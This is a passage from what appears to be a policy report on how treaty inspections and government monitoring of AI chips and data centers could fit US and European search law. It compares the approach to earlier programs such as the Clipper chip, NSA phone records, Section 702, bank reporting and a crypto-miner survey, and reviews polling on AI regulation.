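4. The inspectors arrive with their American escorts. The company can take up to three hours to brief them on the site, including on its confidential business information. They can then look around, examine records, interview staff and take photographs, within the terms of the warrant. The head of the American team decides whether a request to see a particular room or record is reasonable.
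5. If the company still blocks the door, it breaks the law, which forbids anyone to willfully obstruct an authorized inspection.

A challenge inspection moves faster. The OPCW may give the United States as little as 12 hours' notice before its team lands. The owner still gets four hours to consent, and if the owner doesn't, BIS helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if both sides agree.

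The criminal-warrant procedure has had no real test, because no country requested a challenge inspection anywhere in the Convention's first 25 years. It is unclear whether any American company has made the government get an administrative warrant for a routine visit. The president must report to Congress every year on the inspections, but part of the report is classified. The best-known court case about the 1998 law, *Bond v. United States* (2014), was about a woman who spread toxic chemicals on a rival's doorknob, not about an inspection. Congress designed the warrant procedure to reconcile treaty inspections with the Fourth Amendment, but it remains uncertain whether the courts would approve it.

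The president can also refuse an inspection if it may threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that supporters of the treaty called both this power and the ban on sending samples abroad "treaty-breaking". Their complaint has some merit, since any other country could claim the same power. The warrant requirement is easier to defend to other governments because a judge applies it and the treaty allows for it.

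### Managed access

Managed access is a set of inspection rules that let a site hide secrets unrelated to what the inspectors are checking. During a challenge inspection, a chemical company may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off its computers, and limit tests to whether a listed chemical is present. It can also ask inspectors to enter only some buildings, which they choose at random.

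The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses managed access too. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors had visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites without discovering a secret weapons program elsewhere. In 1997 the agency adopted a model for an Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, to look for undeclared nuclear work. The country can arrange a visit in a way that protects commercial secrets, safety, or information that would help others build weapons, but it may not stop inspectors from establishing whether undeclared nuclear material is present.

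The United States brought its own Additional Protocol into force in 2009. As a recognized nuclear power, it can use a national-security exclusion to keep the IAEA away from activities of "direct national security significance" and from related places and information, or it can choose to admit inspectors to such places under managed access. Congress again told officials to seek the owner's consent and then, if necessary, an administrative warrant. For visits with two hours' notice or less, Congress let officials enter without consent or a warrant, but only as far as the Fourth Amendment allows, which leaves the courts to decide when such a visit is lawful.

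Managed access would work well for counting chips. A data center could cover its screens, close off unrelated halls and let inspectors pick servers at random. Suppose a company has registered 50,000 chips in 6,250 servers but has secretly sold 2,000 of them, emptying 250 servers, or 4 percent. If inspectors open 100 servers at random, the chance that they miss every empty one is 0.96^100, or about 2 percent. They would probably catch the company after opening less than 2 percent of its servers. But if the company had emptied only two servers, inspectors opening 100 would have about a 3 percent chance of finding one.

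Managed access would be much harder to apply when inspectors need to check what the chips are computing. A chemical company can log off its computers because the evidence is in its pipes and tanks, but a data center's computers hold both the evidence and the company's most valuable secrets. Inspectors would need either a technical check that reveals only whether a training run complies, or far more access to trade secrets than chemical companies have had to give.

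A national-security exclusion could also exempt too much. Cloud companies that train commercial models also work for the military and intelligence agencies, sometimes with similar chips. If the United States could exempt any building used for defense work, China would want to do the same, and each would worry about what the other was doing in its exempt buildings.

### A draft treaty for AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full draft of an AI treaty. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22.

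Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, with locations and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Monitoring of registered sites would be continuous and could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and devices for switching chips off remotely. Before a training run that needed approval, inspectors representing both the United States and China would have to be at the site and agree in writing. The treaty's technical staff could examine all the code and training data under supervision, and could ask for copies of the model.

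None of the draft's articles mention domestic warrants or an owner's right to refuse. The commentary cites the 1998 chemical weapons law as an example of a country regulating its own companies to carry out a treaty, but does not discuss that law's warrant rules. It suggests that the US government could use eminent domain, with compensation, to gather scattered chips into monitored sites. An earlier draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, comes with a warning that its writers are "not well-versed in international law". *Governing AI R&D* (Mark, 2025), a separate legal study that a MIRI researcher supervised, covers lawsuits that AI rules might face under the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law, but not challenges to searches.

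Each country can write its own warrant rules, so a treaty does not have to contain them. But the draft agreement requires a country to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours and, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, makes no allowance for constitutional limits on searches. If an American judge refused a warrant, the United States would have to violate either the agreement or the Constitution. Copying one sentence from the convention into the draft would mostly fix this.

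Some of the draft's inspections would fit American law easily. Congress could authorize regular chip counts by adapting the 1998 law, with random selection, annual limits and an administrative warrant if the owner refuses. This approach would not suit permanently stationed inspectors, because warrants under that law cover a single visit with a start and an end date. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear power plants, where the government stations two resident inspectors, and to slaughterhouses, which may not operate without a federal inspector on site. Both kinds of business need federal permission to operate, and Congress would probably have to create a similar requirement for large AI data centers.

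The draft's challenge inspections would need only "credible information about dangerous AI activities", which could fall short of probable cause. Time would be less of a problem, because if an owner had four hours to consent, as chemical companies do, the government would still have 20 hours to seek a warrant. The United States could also veto an inspection on its own soil, since the draft requires the American and Chinese governments to agree on each one. That would protect American owners, but it would also let China block inspection of a secret project.

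While inspectors waited to enter a suspected site, foreign officials could inspect any people or vehicles leaving it. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 generally excludes departing staff and their private cars from an inspection. An engineer going home with a laptop has their own Fourth Amendment rights, which the data center's owner cannot waive. A warrant to search the building would not ordinarily cover everyone leaving it.

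Scher and colleagues also suggest visiting every aluminum smelter, because smelters use as much power as large data centers and someone might have converted one. This resembles searching a whole city for stolen goods, which the Supreme Court contrasted with housing inspections in *Camara*. Satellite images or electricity records could narrow the list first. If a smelter drew full power but shipped no aluminum, the government might well have probable cause.

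Under the draft, the American and Chinese governments would also receive everything the technical staff learned, unfiltered. An American company would therefore have to worry that Chinese intelligence and American prosecutors might both read a report on its data center. Congress could limit how prosecutors used such reports, but it could not control what China did with them.

### How data centers differ from chemical plants

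The draft would cover many more sites than the chemical treaty does. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would have to be registered, which would bring in university laboratories and start-ups. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows only 20 routine inspections a year across all American plants that handle the more common chemicals. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because someone could evade a higher one by combining many small clusters, but each additional site adds another owner who might refuse entry. Starting with a higher limit would let officials cover most of the world's computing power with far fewer inspections, since most AI chips are in relatively few buildings.

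The secrets are also easier to steal. A chemist who tours a plant may learn something about how it works but could not rebuild it from memory, while someone who copies a model's weights has the model itself. The draft treaty forbids inspectors to take storage devices or data out of a training site, yet it lets the treaty's technical staff request copies of the model during and after training. The 1998 chemical law lets companies sue the United States for harm that inspectors cause, but similar compensation might be worth little if a model leaked, because a court could not undo what a rival had learned from it.

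AI equipment and methods also change faster than treaties do. Bernabei and colleagues recall that seven years passed between the first American plan for international control of nuclear material and the speech that started serious talks. The IAEA's founding statute took four more years to negotiate and bring into force. Over 11 years, a data center might replace its chips two or three times. The draft would therefore let the head of its technical body change the computing limits immediately for 30 days when delay would be dangerous. Keeping a change longer would require American and Chinese approval.

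Fast changes to the chip limit could cause a legal problem in the United States, because a judge can issue an inspection warrant only under American law. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce decisions that countries had made under an ozone-layer treaty after the Senate approved it. The court doubted that Congress could hand lawmaking power to an international body. If the AI body lowered its limit from 16 chips to eight, a company with 12 could argue on the same grounds that the new limit was unenforceable. To address this, Congress could let the Commerce Department adopt new limits by regulation, within a range set in the statute.

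### Business premises in European law

European law also protects businesses from searches, but it relies less on warrants. In November 1985, French officials investigating illegal agreements among road builders visited 56 companies on the same day and took several thousand documents, all without a court order. Three of the companies took France to the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the European Convention on Human Rights.

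Article 8 of that Convention protects everyone's private life, home and correspondence. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the court held that a company's "home" can include its offices, and that France had violated Article 8. French law had let the officials decide the number, length and scope of searches without a judge's approval. The court suggested, however, that governments may have more freedom to search business premises than private homes.

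The court does not always require a warrant. In a 2014 case about a Czech bakery company, it indicated that thorough court review after an inspection can make up for the lack of a warrant, though the Czech courts' review had been too weak. The European Union's top court likewise accepted in 2015 that the European Commission, the EU's executive, can carry out antitrust inspections without a judge's advance approval. A European country could therefore probably allow unannounced chip counts without warrants if the law set clear limits and companies could challenge the visits afterward. To do the same, an American government would have to persuade a court that data centers are closely regulated.

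The EU's AI Act relies on demands for information. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks if its general-purpose model meets the Act's threshold for "systemic risk", normally 10^25 training operations. Developers must also test such models for serious risks, protect them against theft and keep technical documents about them. As adopted in 2024, the Act allowed the Commission to start enforcing these duties in August 2026.

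To check compliance with the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs from providers of general-purpose AI models. Each time, it must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access through the software interface that customers use or by other technical means, including access to source code. The Act's provisions on these models do not let the Commission enter a data center by force, although national regulators have some powers to inspect premises under general product-safety law.

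A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has a right to respond before the Commission imposes the fine, and EU judges can cancel or reduce it. This is roughly comparable to precompliance review in the United States, with two differences. The Commission makes the first decision in its own investigation, and a developer that resists and then loses in court may still have to pay.

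American developers that offer their models in Europe have to answer these demands, and they can't invoke the Fourth Amendment against the European Commission. The Commission could therefore examine an American company's source code without a warrant, while an American agency might need one to take the same code from the company's cloud provider.

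## How earlier monitoring programs lasted or failed

A monitoring program can fail even if it is legal. No court ruled against the Clipper chip, a 1993 plan to give the government spare keys to encrypted telephones, but the government abandoned it within about three years. Bank reporting has lasted since 1970, although bankers, privacy groups and some Supreme Court justices have criticized it. A 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners, the closest case to compute monitoring, lasted five weeks.

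### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed it for telephones, because officials feared that strong encryption would soon make wiretaps useless. The chip encrypted calls but left the police a way in:

1. Each chip had a serial number and its own secret key. The government split a copy of that key into two parts and gave one to an agency in the Commerce Department and the other to an agency in the Treasury.
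2. When a call began, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key for scrambling it. The chip encrypted a copy of the temporary key with its own secret key. It sent the result along with the call, together with its serial number and a checksum, a short code that let the receiving chip confirm that the package was genuine.
3. Police with authority for a wiretap could read the serial number, get both parts of the chip's key from the two agencies, recover the temporary key and listen.

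Splitting the key prevented either agency from listening alone, but both belonged to the executive branch. Under the Justice Department's procedures for releasing keys, a defendant could not get evidence excluded on the grounds that officials had broken those procedures. The NSA kept the encryption method secret, though it let five outside experts review it briefly.

Congress never passed a law on the Clipper chip. The administration adopted it in February 1994 as a voluntary federal standard and hoped that government orders and favorable export rules would make it common. About 320 people and organizations had commented on the proposal, nearly all against it. In a Time/CNN poll that March, 80 percent opposed the chip after hearing a description of it, and two-thirds thought the privacy of phone calls mattered more than preserving police wiretaps. Many respondents had probably never heard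 of the chip before the poll, so the wording of the description may have considerably affected the 80 percent figure.

Then Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the checksum was too short. It was only 16 bits long, so it had 65,536 possible values, and a user could generate random packages until one passed. This took Blaze's test equipment about 42 minutes on average. The receiving chip would accept that package, but the police would find no usable key in it, so a criminal could have used the NSA's own encryption without the police being able to decrypt the messages. The delay made the trick impractical for most phone calls, but not for email or stored files.

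A modern chip's signed reply to a location check is far too long to guess in this way. But Blaze found the flaw within months of getting the equipment, and an open design would probably have exposed it before the government committed to the system. Anyone who designs a compliance check for AI chips must also decide whether to let outsiders attack it first.

In July 1994, Vice President Gore told Congress that the administration would consider alternatives to Clipper for computer networks. Later proposals to let private companies hold the keys also failed. The government had been the main buyer of Clipper telephones. Foreign customers had an obvious reason to avoid a product whose spare key the US government held, much as Nvidia now fears that foreign customers will avoid chips with a kill switch. In 2000 the administration dropped most of its limits on exporting strong encryption, and Congress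 has never required companies to keep a spare key for the government.

### Bulk phone records

Unlike Clipper, which was publicly known, the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records was secret. It began after the attacks of September 11, 2001, on the president's authority alone. In 2006 the government moved the program under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI request business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The requests went to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and usually hears only from the government. The court accepted the argument that nearly everyone's records were relevant because analysts might need any of them to trace a suspect's contacts.

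Every day, phone companies sent the NSA records showing the numbers on each call, its time and its length, but not what anyone said. Analysts could start from a number they reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism, then look at its contacts, those people's contacts, and one step further. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, calculated that if each number had 75 new contacts, a single search would reach more than 420,000 numbers (75 × 75 × 75).

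In June 2013 the Guardian published one of the court's orders, obtained from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Officials responded that NSA surveillance had helped to disrupt 54 terrorist plots and other activities. In January 2014 the oversight board reported that it had found no case in which the phone program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Three of its five members also concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the program.

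Judges disagreed about whether the NSA's bulk collection of phone records was constitutional. In December 2013 a federal judge in Washington found the program probably unconstitutional, and eleven days later a judge in New York upheld it under the third-party doctrine. An appeals court in New York avoided the constitutional question in 2015 by ruling, like the majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, that Congress had never authorized collection on this scale. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government had cited as its authority, expired on June 1 of that year. The next day Congress replaced the program with a narrower one, in which phone companies kept the records and the NSA needed a court's approval for each number it wanted to trace.

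The NSA's replacement phone-records program had a clear statute and a judge's approval for each target, but it still failed. In 2017 the NSA had 40 targets but received more than 500 million records, many of them duplicates. The following year it announced it was deleting everything it had collected under the new law, because phone companies had sent it some records it had no right to receive. It shut the program down in early 2019. According to the oversight board, the program cost about $100 million and gave the FBI new information only twice. The legal authority expired in March 2020.

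Later that year another appeals court reviewed the conviction of a San Diego taxi driver for sending money to a Somali terrorist group, the case officials had most often cited as a success. The judges held that the original program had violated the law, but they upheld the conviction because the phone records had contributed so little to it. They added that the classified file, which they had read, did not support the impression officials had given the public.

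### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also grew out of a secret program from 2001, but Congress wrote this program into law in 2008, after the New York Times had exposed it. The law lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies. Once a year, the surveillance court reviews the rules for choosing targets and handling what the agencies collect, but it does not approve individual targets, who numbered about 292,000 in 2024.

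Six months after its report on phone records, the oversight board reviewed Section 702 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that Congress had clearly authorized the core of the program and that the program had helped uncover plots the government would otherwise have missed. The same five members served on the board for both reports, so general hostility to surveillance does not explain the earlier verdict.

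The main objection to Section 702 is that it also collects messages between foreign targets and Americans, which the FBI can search by an American's name without a warrant. According to a court opinion released in 2023, agents had improperly searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign and for people arrested in the racial-justice protests of 2020. The FBI tightened its rules, and its reported searches about Americans fell from as many as 3.4 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023, though part of the drop came from a new way of counting.

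When Congress renewed the law in April 2024, a proposal to require warrants for most such searches failed in the House in a 212–212 tie. The renewal also widened the range of companies that have to help. Congress wrote the law with email and telephone companies in mind, but it now covers most service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, including companies that house other companies' servers. The New York Times reported that officials were thinking of data centers. The law still permits only foreign-intelligence collection, so it does not let anyone count chips or check training runs.

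That renewal lasted only two years. In April 2026 House leaders tried to extend the law for five years and then for 18 months, but Republican defections defeated both attempts, according to Michigan Public (2026). PBS's *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies* reports that about 20 Republicans joined most Democrats, and that Congress then extended the law by only ten days. The House later passed a three-year bill by 235 to 191. ABC News (2026) reported that the bill would increase criminal penalties for abuse and require the FBI to write a statement for searches involving Americans, but expected it to face trouble in the Senate.

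Congress instead extended Section 702 for 45 days. Senator Ron Wyden, who has long wanted a warrant requirement, supported the extension only after a deal to seek the release of a classified surveillance-court opinion from March 17, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). Before the 45 days ran out, President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. Democrats then opposed any extension, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). On June 11 the House voted one down, and EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) predicted that the law would lapse. It lapsed the next night, for the first time since 2008.

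The surveillance continued after the law lapsed because the court had approved new rules in March 2026, and the statute keeps each approval valid for its full year even if the law expires. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points out that Yahoo tested a similar clause in 2008. Yahoo refused an order during a gap between two surveillance laws, and the court ruled the order was still valid. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union, which opposes the program in its present form, told States Newsroom that the lapse would have "no immediate consequences".

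Collection can continue until March 17, 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Supporters have therefore tried to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January. Senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching it to the annual defense bill, which congressional leaders also chose for the Chip Security Act. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Rep. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, predicting "a very different 702" if Congress waits. Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

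### Bank reporting

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 has no expiration date, so its supporters have never had to win a vote to renew it. Congress passed it mainly to stop Americans from hiding money in secret foreign accounts. In *Shultz*, the Supreme Court upheld the cash reports required under the act.

Banks complied poorly at first. In 1985 the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report $1.2 billion in cash transfers with foreign banks. The scandal and the growing campaign against drug trafficking led Congress to strengthen the system. In 1986 it made money laundering a crime and banned people from splitting up transactions to stay below the reporting threshold. In 1992 it authorized the Treasury to require reports of suspicious activity, whatever the amount, and forbade banks to tell customers about those reports.

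Public opposition stopped one expansion of bank monitoring, at least for a while. In December 1998, federal banking regulators proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required banks to establish where each customer's money came from, work out what transactions to expect, and watch for anything unusual. One regulator received more than 250,000 comments, nearly all hostile. The regulators withdrew the proposal in March 1999.

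After September 11, Congress ordered banks to verify their customers' identities and made fighting terrorism one of the purposes of bank reporting. A Treasury rule that took effect in 2018 required banks to build a risk profile of each customer and monitor accounts for suspicious transactions. Banks now do much of what the public rejected in 1999. A serious AI-enabled attack could likewise quickly revive the 2024 proposal for cloud companies, perhaps in a broader form.

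The system also grew without a vote to expand it, because the Treasury kept the reporting threshold at $10,000 for more than half a century. In 1972, $10,000 was worth more than $75,000 in today's money. In the 2023 fiscal year, financial companies filed about 20.8 million cash reports and 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity. Inflation thus had the same effect as the lower threshold that Justice Powell had warned about in *Shultz*, and cheaper chips would effectively lower a fixed computing threshold too.

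Investigators regularly defend the reports as useful for tracing drug money and fraud. Bankers complain about the cost, and privacy groups object that the government collects records on millions of people it does not suspect. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies had looked at only a small share of the cash reports. None of these criticisms has come close to ending the program, though the government dropped part of it in 2025 when it exempted American companies from the newer ownership reports.

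### The survey of cryptocurrency miners

The U.S. government's attempt to survey cryptocurrency miners offers lessons for governments that want to locate AI data centers, because miners also run warehouses full of specialized computers. In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, decided to collect monthly figures on miners' electricity use. The survey would also have identified mining sites and their power sources. The EIA estimated that mining consumed up to 2.3 percent of the country's electricity, according to the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension* (2024).

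A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed survey and take public comments before sending it out. The EIA instead asked the White House budget office for emergency approval and received it two days later. It argued that a rising Bitcoin price was encouraging mining during a cold snap that was already straining power grids. According to Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024), the miners answered that they are among the first customers to cut their use in cold snaps.

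Riot Platforms, which mines Bitcoin in Rockdale, Texas, and the Texas Blockchain Council sued on February 22. They were represented by the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which later took the Coinbase customer James Harper's case to the Supreme Court. The lawsuit relied mainly on the Paperwork Reduction Act and the general law on agency procedure, not the Fourth Amendment. The plaintiffs also accused the EIA of bowing to political influence (Rowe, 2024, *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey*). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a prominent critic of the industry, had pressed the Energy Department to make miners disclose their power use.

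The next day Judge Alan Albright temporarily ordered the agency to stop collecting data from the plaintiffs and their members, and to lock away what it already had. He found that the plaintiffs would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable injury", according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Group Wins Pause on Energy Use Data Disclosure to DOE* (2024). He never ruled on whether the survey was lawful. By March 1 the government had withdrawn it and settled. Baker McKenzie reports that the EIA agreed to destroy every answer it had received or might still receive, and to go through public comment before trying again.

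The EIA estimated in the Federal Register that 82 companies would each spend only half an hour a month on the form. The miners mainly objected to disclosing information they considered commercially sensitive, and the agency's hurry gave them an easy way to challenge the request. The EIA had legal authority to ask for the information under a 1974 energy law, which the settlement left unchanged.

In July 2024 the EIA started over with a public listening session, where officials asked 115 attendees what the survey should cover. It then planned to take public comment for 60 days, and for another 30 after revisions, according to The Block's *Dept. of Energy begins process of drafting a new bitcoin miner survey* (2024). Stephen Harvey, an adviser at the agency, said its surveys are usually uncontroversial, but "that might not be true this time", according to Inside Climate News' *US Government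 Launches New Attempt to Gather Data on Electricity Usage*.

### From miners to data centers

The EIA has been much more careful with data centers. In March 2026 it began three voluntary trial surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies operating data centers (EIA, 2026). Warren again asked for a mandatory survey, this time with Josh Hawley, a Republican senator. In an April reply to Warren, the EIA promised to develop one through the ordinary comment procedure after more trials (EIA, 2026).

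On November 27 the agency proposed an annual survey of every data center in the country designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), about 1,400 respondents would each spend nearly nine hours a year on it, 50 percent more than the miners' form would have taken. Comments are due by January 26, 2027. The notice does not specify whether companies will have to answer, although the agency's April letter suggests that they will.

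One megawatt can power roughly 800 H100 chips, so the survey would reach far smaller sites than the 2023 executive order, which covered clusters of around 100,000 chips. But it would be of little use for catching smugglers. The EIA plans to publish only totals and to collect the data under a 2018 confidentiality law, which forbids agencies to use data collected for statistical purposes for law enforcement or regulation. The Commerce Department would have to make its own list of AI chips if it wanted one.

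That restriction may be the most useful thing for Congress to copy, because a company has less to fear from answering honestly if the agency cannot pass its answer to a prosecutor. But a compute register that nobody may use to enforce the rules would show how much computing power the country has without revealing who is misusing it.

Officials are also starting to get information from the companies that supply the power. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) that Congress passed a bill on December 1 to add computing sites to an existing EIA form that electric utilities fill in. It also reports that federal energy regulators have approved a plan for utilities to list customers drawing 50 megawatts or more. Fifty megawatts would run about 40,000 H100 chips, not counting cooling, so such a list would include the biggest AI clusters even if their operators refused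 to answer surveys.

### Comparing the five programs

| Program | Public or secret | Legal basis | Independent review | Whom it covered | Evidence of benefit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Public plan, secret encryption method | Voluntary standard, no statute | Wiretap order; agencies held the keys | Buyers of the chip | None | Abandoned by about 1996 |
| Bulk phone records | Secret until 2013 | President's authority, then a strained reading of a 2001 law | Secret court; oversight board after disclosure | Customers of major phone companies | Board found no decisive case | Ended in 2015; successor stopped in 2019 |
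| Section 702 | Public law, secret targets | 2008 statute with an expiration date | Yearly court approval; oversight board | Foreigners abroad, and Americans who talk to them | Board found it valuable | Lapsed in June 2026; collection may continue to March 2027 |
| Bank reporting | Public rules; suspicious-activity reports hidden from customers | 1970 statute with no expiration date | No judge approves routine reports | Bank customers generally | Investigators value it; they read few cash reports | In force |
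| Crypto-mining survey | Public | 1974 statute, emergency procedure | Budget office, then a judge | 82 companies | Stopped too early to tell | Withdrawn after five weeks; data destroyed |

How broad a program was does not explain whether it lasted. Bank reporting covers most of the country and has lasted, while the mining survey covered only 82 companies and failed fastest. Narrow programs can be easier to stop, because a few companies with a lot at stake will pay for lawyers, whereas a bank customer loses little from any one report. A rule for large training runs would mostly affect companies that can afford to sue.

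A clear statute seems to matter more. Both programs that lasted had one, while Clipper had none and the original phone program relied on a reading of the law that an appeals court rejected. The mining survey had a statute but skipped the usual procedure. A clear statute was not enough for the second phone program, which also had court approval but ended because it produced little and broke its own rules. Congress can give a chip register a solid legal basis, but someone will eventually ask what violations it has detected.

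Secrecy badly hurt the phone program once the public learned about it, partly because officials had defended the program with claims that outsiders could not check. Section 702 also began in secret, but it survived after Congress debated it and made the basic rules public. The government could publish what chip monitoring collects and how often it finds violations without naming the companies under investigation.

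The independent oversight board's reports damaged one program and helped defend another. Its criticism of the first made its support for Section 702 more credible. But a review body also needs protection itself. In January 2025 Trump removed the board's Democratic members, which left it too few members to take formal action, so it could not play the same part in the 2026 debate.

The programs that lasted also expanded the most. Each new purpose added officials who used the information and would argue for keeping it, so expansion may have helped these programs last even as it proved their critics right. How long a program lasts is therefore a poor measure of whether it respects civil liberties. A chip register that began with export enforcement and later served tax collectors, immigration officers and local police might become almost impossible to repeal.

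Whether a program lasts may depend as much on what happens if Congress does nothing as on any of these factors. Bank reporting continues by default, while the phone program and Section 702 needed new votes to continue. Section 702's expiration date gave its opponents bargaining power, though the clause that kept court approvals in force after that date reduced it. If Congress wants a chip program to face regular scrutiny, it would need to set an end date and decide in advance whether collection should continue past it and whether records already collected should be kept.

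These five cases were chosen because they are well known or resemble compute monitoring, so they cannot prove why any program lasted or failed. The programs differed in many ways, and the September 11 attacks strengthened both of those that survived. Clipper was also weak because people could decline to buy it, which had little to do with civil liberties.

Bank reporting is the strongest evidence that monitoring can last without public trust. The 1998 proposal provoked a huge protest, but most of what it proposed became law anyway. Perhaps customers tolerate the system because they rarely notice it, or because banks do the work and take the blame. Either explanation suggests that a little-noticed reporting duty on a few cloud companies could last for decades without much public support.

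## Surveys and public responses to monitoring

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want the government to regulate AI. But no survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked whether officials should be able to search a data center, whether they should need a warrant, or whether they should be allowed to check what a company's chips are computing. The evidence on whether those monitored and the wider public believe a monitoring program has the right to operate (its legitimacy) therefore comes from survey questions on related subjects, older research on surveillance, and the reactions of companies and foreign governments.

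### What pollsters have asked

When asked broadly about AI regulation in the summer of 2026, 68 percent of adults said the government had done "too little," according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026). The center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports that in an earlier round of the same survey, only 8 percent thought it had done too much. The question did not specify a rule, so people could answer "too little" because they were worried about deepfakes, lost jobs or children using chatbots.

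The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation showed people short briefings and the best arguments on each side, then asked about specific government powers over AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 79 percent favored a government test before companies could use such programs, 78 percent favored government audits of programs already in use, and 74 percent favored making companies tell the government on request how they had trained their programs.

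A majority of the same people found it convincing that this last rule would be government overreach and violate companies' privacy. Since 74 percent supported the rule, at least 24 percent must have supported it despite finding this objection convincing. They seem to have thought that company privacy matters but that a good enough reason can outweigh it. But the audits they approved would check a product for bias, lawbreaking and security flaws, and the proposal did not suggest that officials would enter a server hall.

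The poll most relevant to chip tracking is the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026). In it, 60 percent of likely voters supported the Chip Security Act and 15 percent opposed it, with majority support among Republicans, Democrats and independents. The institute's summary describes a bill that would make exporters add "security checks" and report signs of diversion to banned countries or users. The summary focuses on foreign smugglers and does not mention location tracking, the most disputed part of the bill. Voters might respond differently to a poll that described a government register of chip owners.

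Sponsors can also choose which worry to ask about. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from TechNet, a technology trade group, found that 69 percent of voters were concerned that other countries were moving faster on AI. The AI Policy Institute found that two-thirds of respondents ranked keeping powerful AI from America's adversaries above faster innovation, a view that someone worried about other countries' progress could easily share.

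Support may fall when the government singles out one company. In another poll by the institute, covered by the Miami Herald, 76 percent of Democrats, 64 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of independents supported a formal government review process for AI models. In February 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military uses of Anthropic's models, pollsters asked about using emergency laws to make an AI company comply. ITIF's *调查:大多数美国人认为应该允许科技公司设定人工智能限制* (2026) reports that 45 percent were opposed and 35 percent in favor. The Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which also contains the inspection power in section 705. The two questions differ too much to compare directly, but the second result suggests that public support for AI rules may not extend to every attempt to compel AI companies.

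International inspection has received even less attention. In the Maryland survey, 74 percent wanted a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons and an international agency to enforce it, down from 81 percent in 2024. The question did not cover data centers or describe what the agency's inspectors could do.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) describe an experiment in which people in seven countries chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for governing AI. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first. Respondents in five countries preferred international rules, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national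 ones. An agreement to inspect data centers would need both the United States and China to take part.

Their study also shows why support for "regulating AI" is poor evidence of support for surveillance. One part concerned AI in policing, where many people worry about surveillance and civil liberties. Someone who wanted strict rules on police use of AI may well have wanted the government to watch people less.

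| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19, 2026; 1,320 US adults | Government regulation of AI so far | 68% "too little" |
| Program for Public Consultation | July 30–August 7, 2025; 1,202 US adults | Government audits of decision-making AI | 78% in favor |
| AI Policy Institute | June 18, 2026; 1,023 likely voters | Chip Security Act, described as security checks and reports | 60% support, 15% oppose |
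| Miami Herald | June 10–11, 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Formal government review process | Majorities in both parties |
| ITIF | February 25, 2026; 1,976 US adults | Emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | 35% support, 45% oppose |
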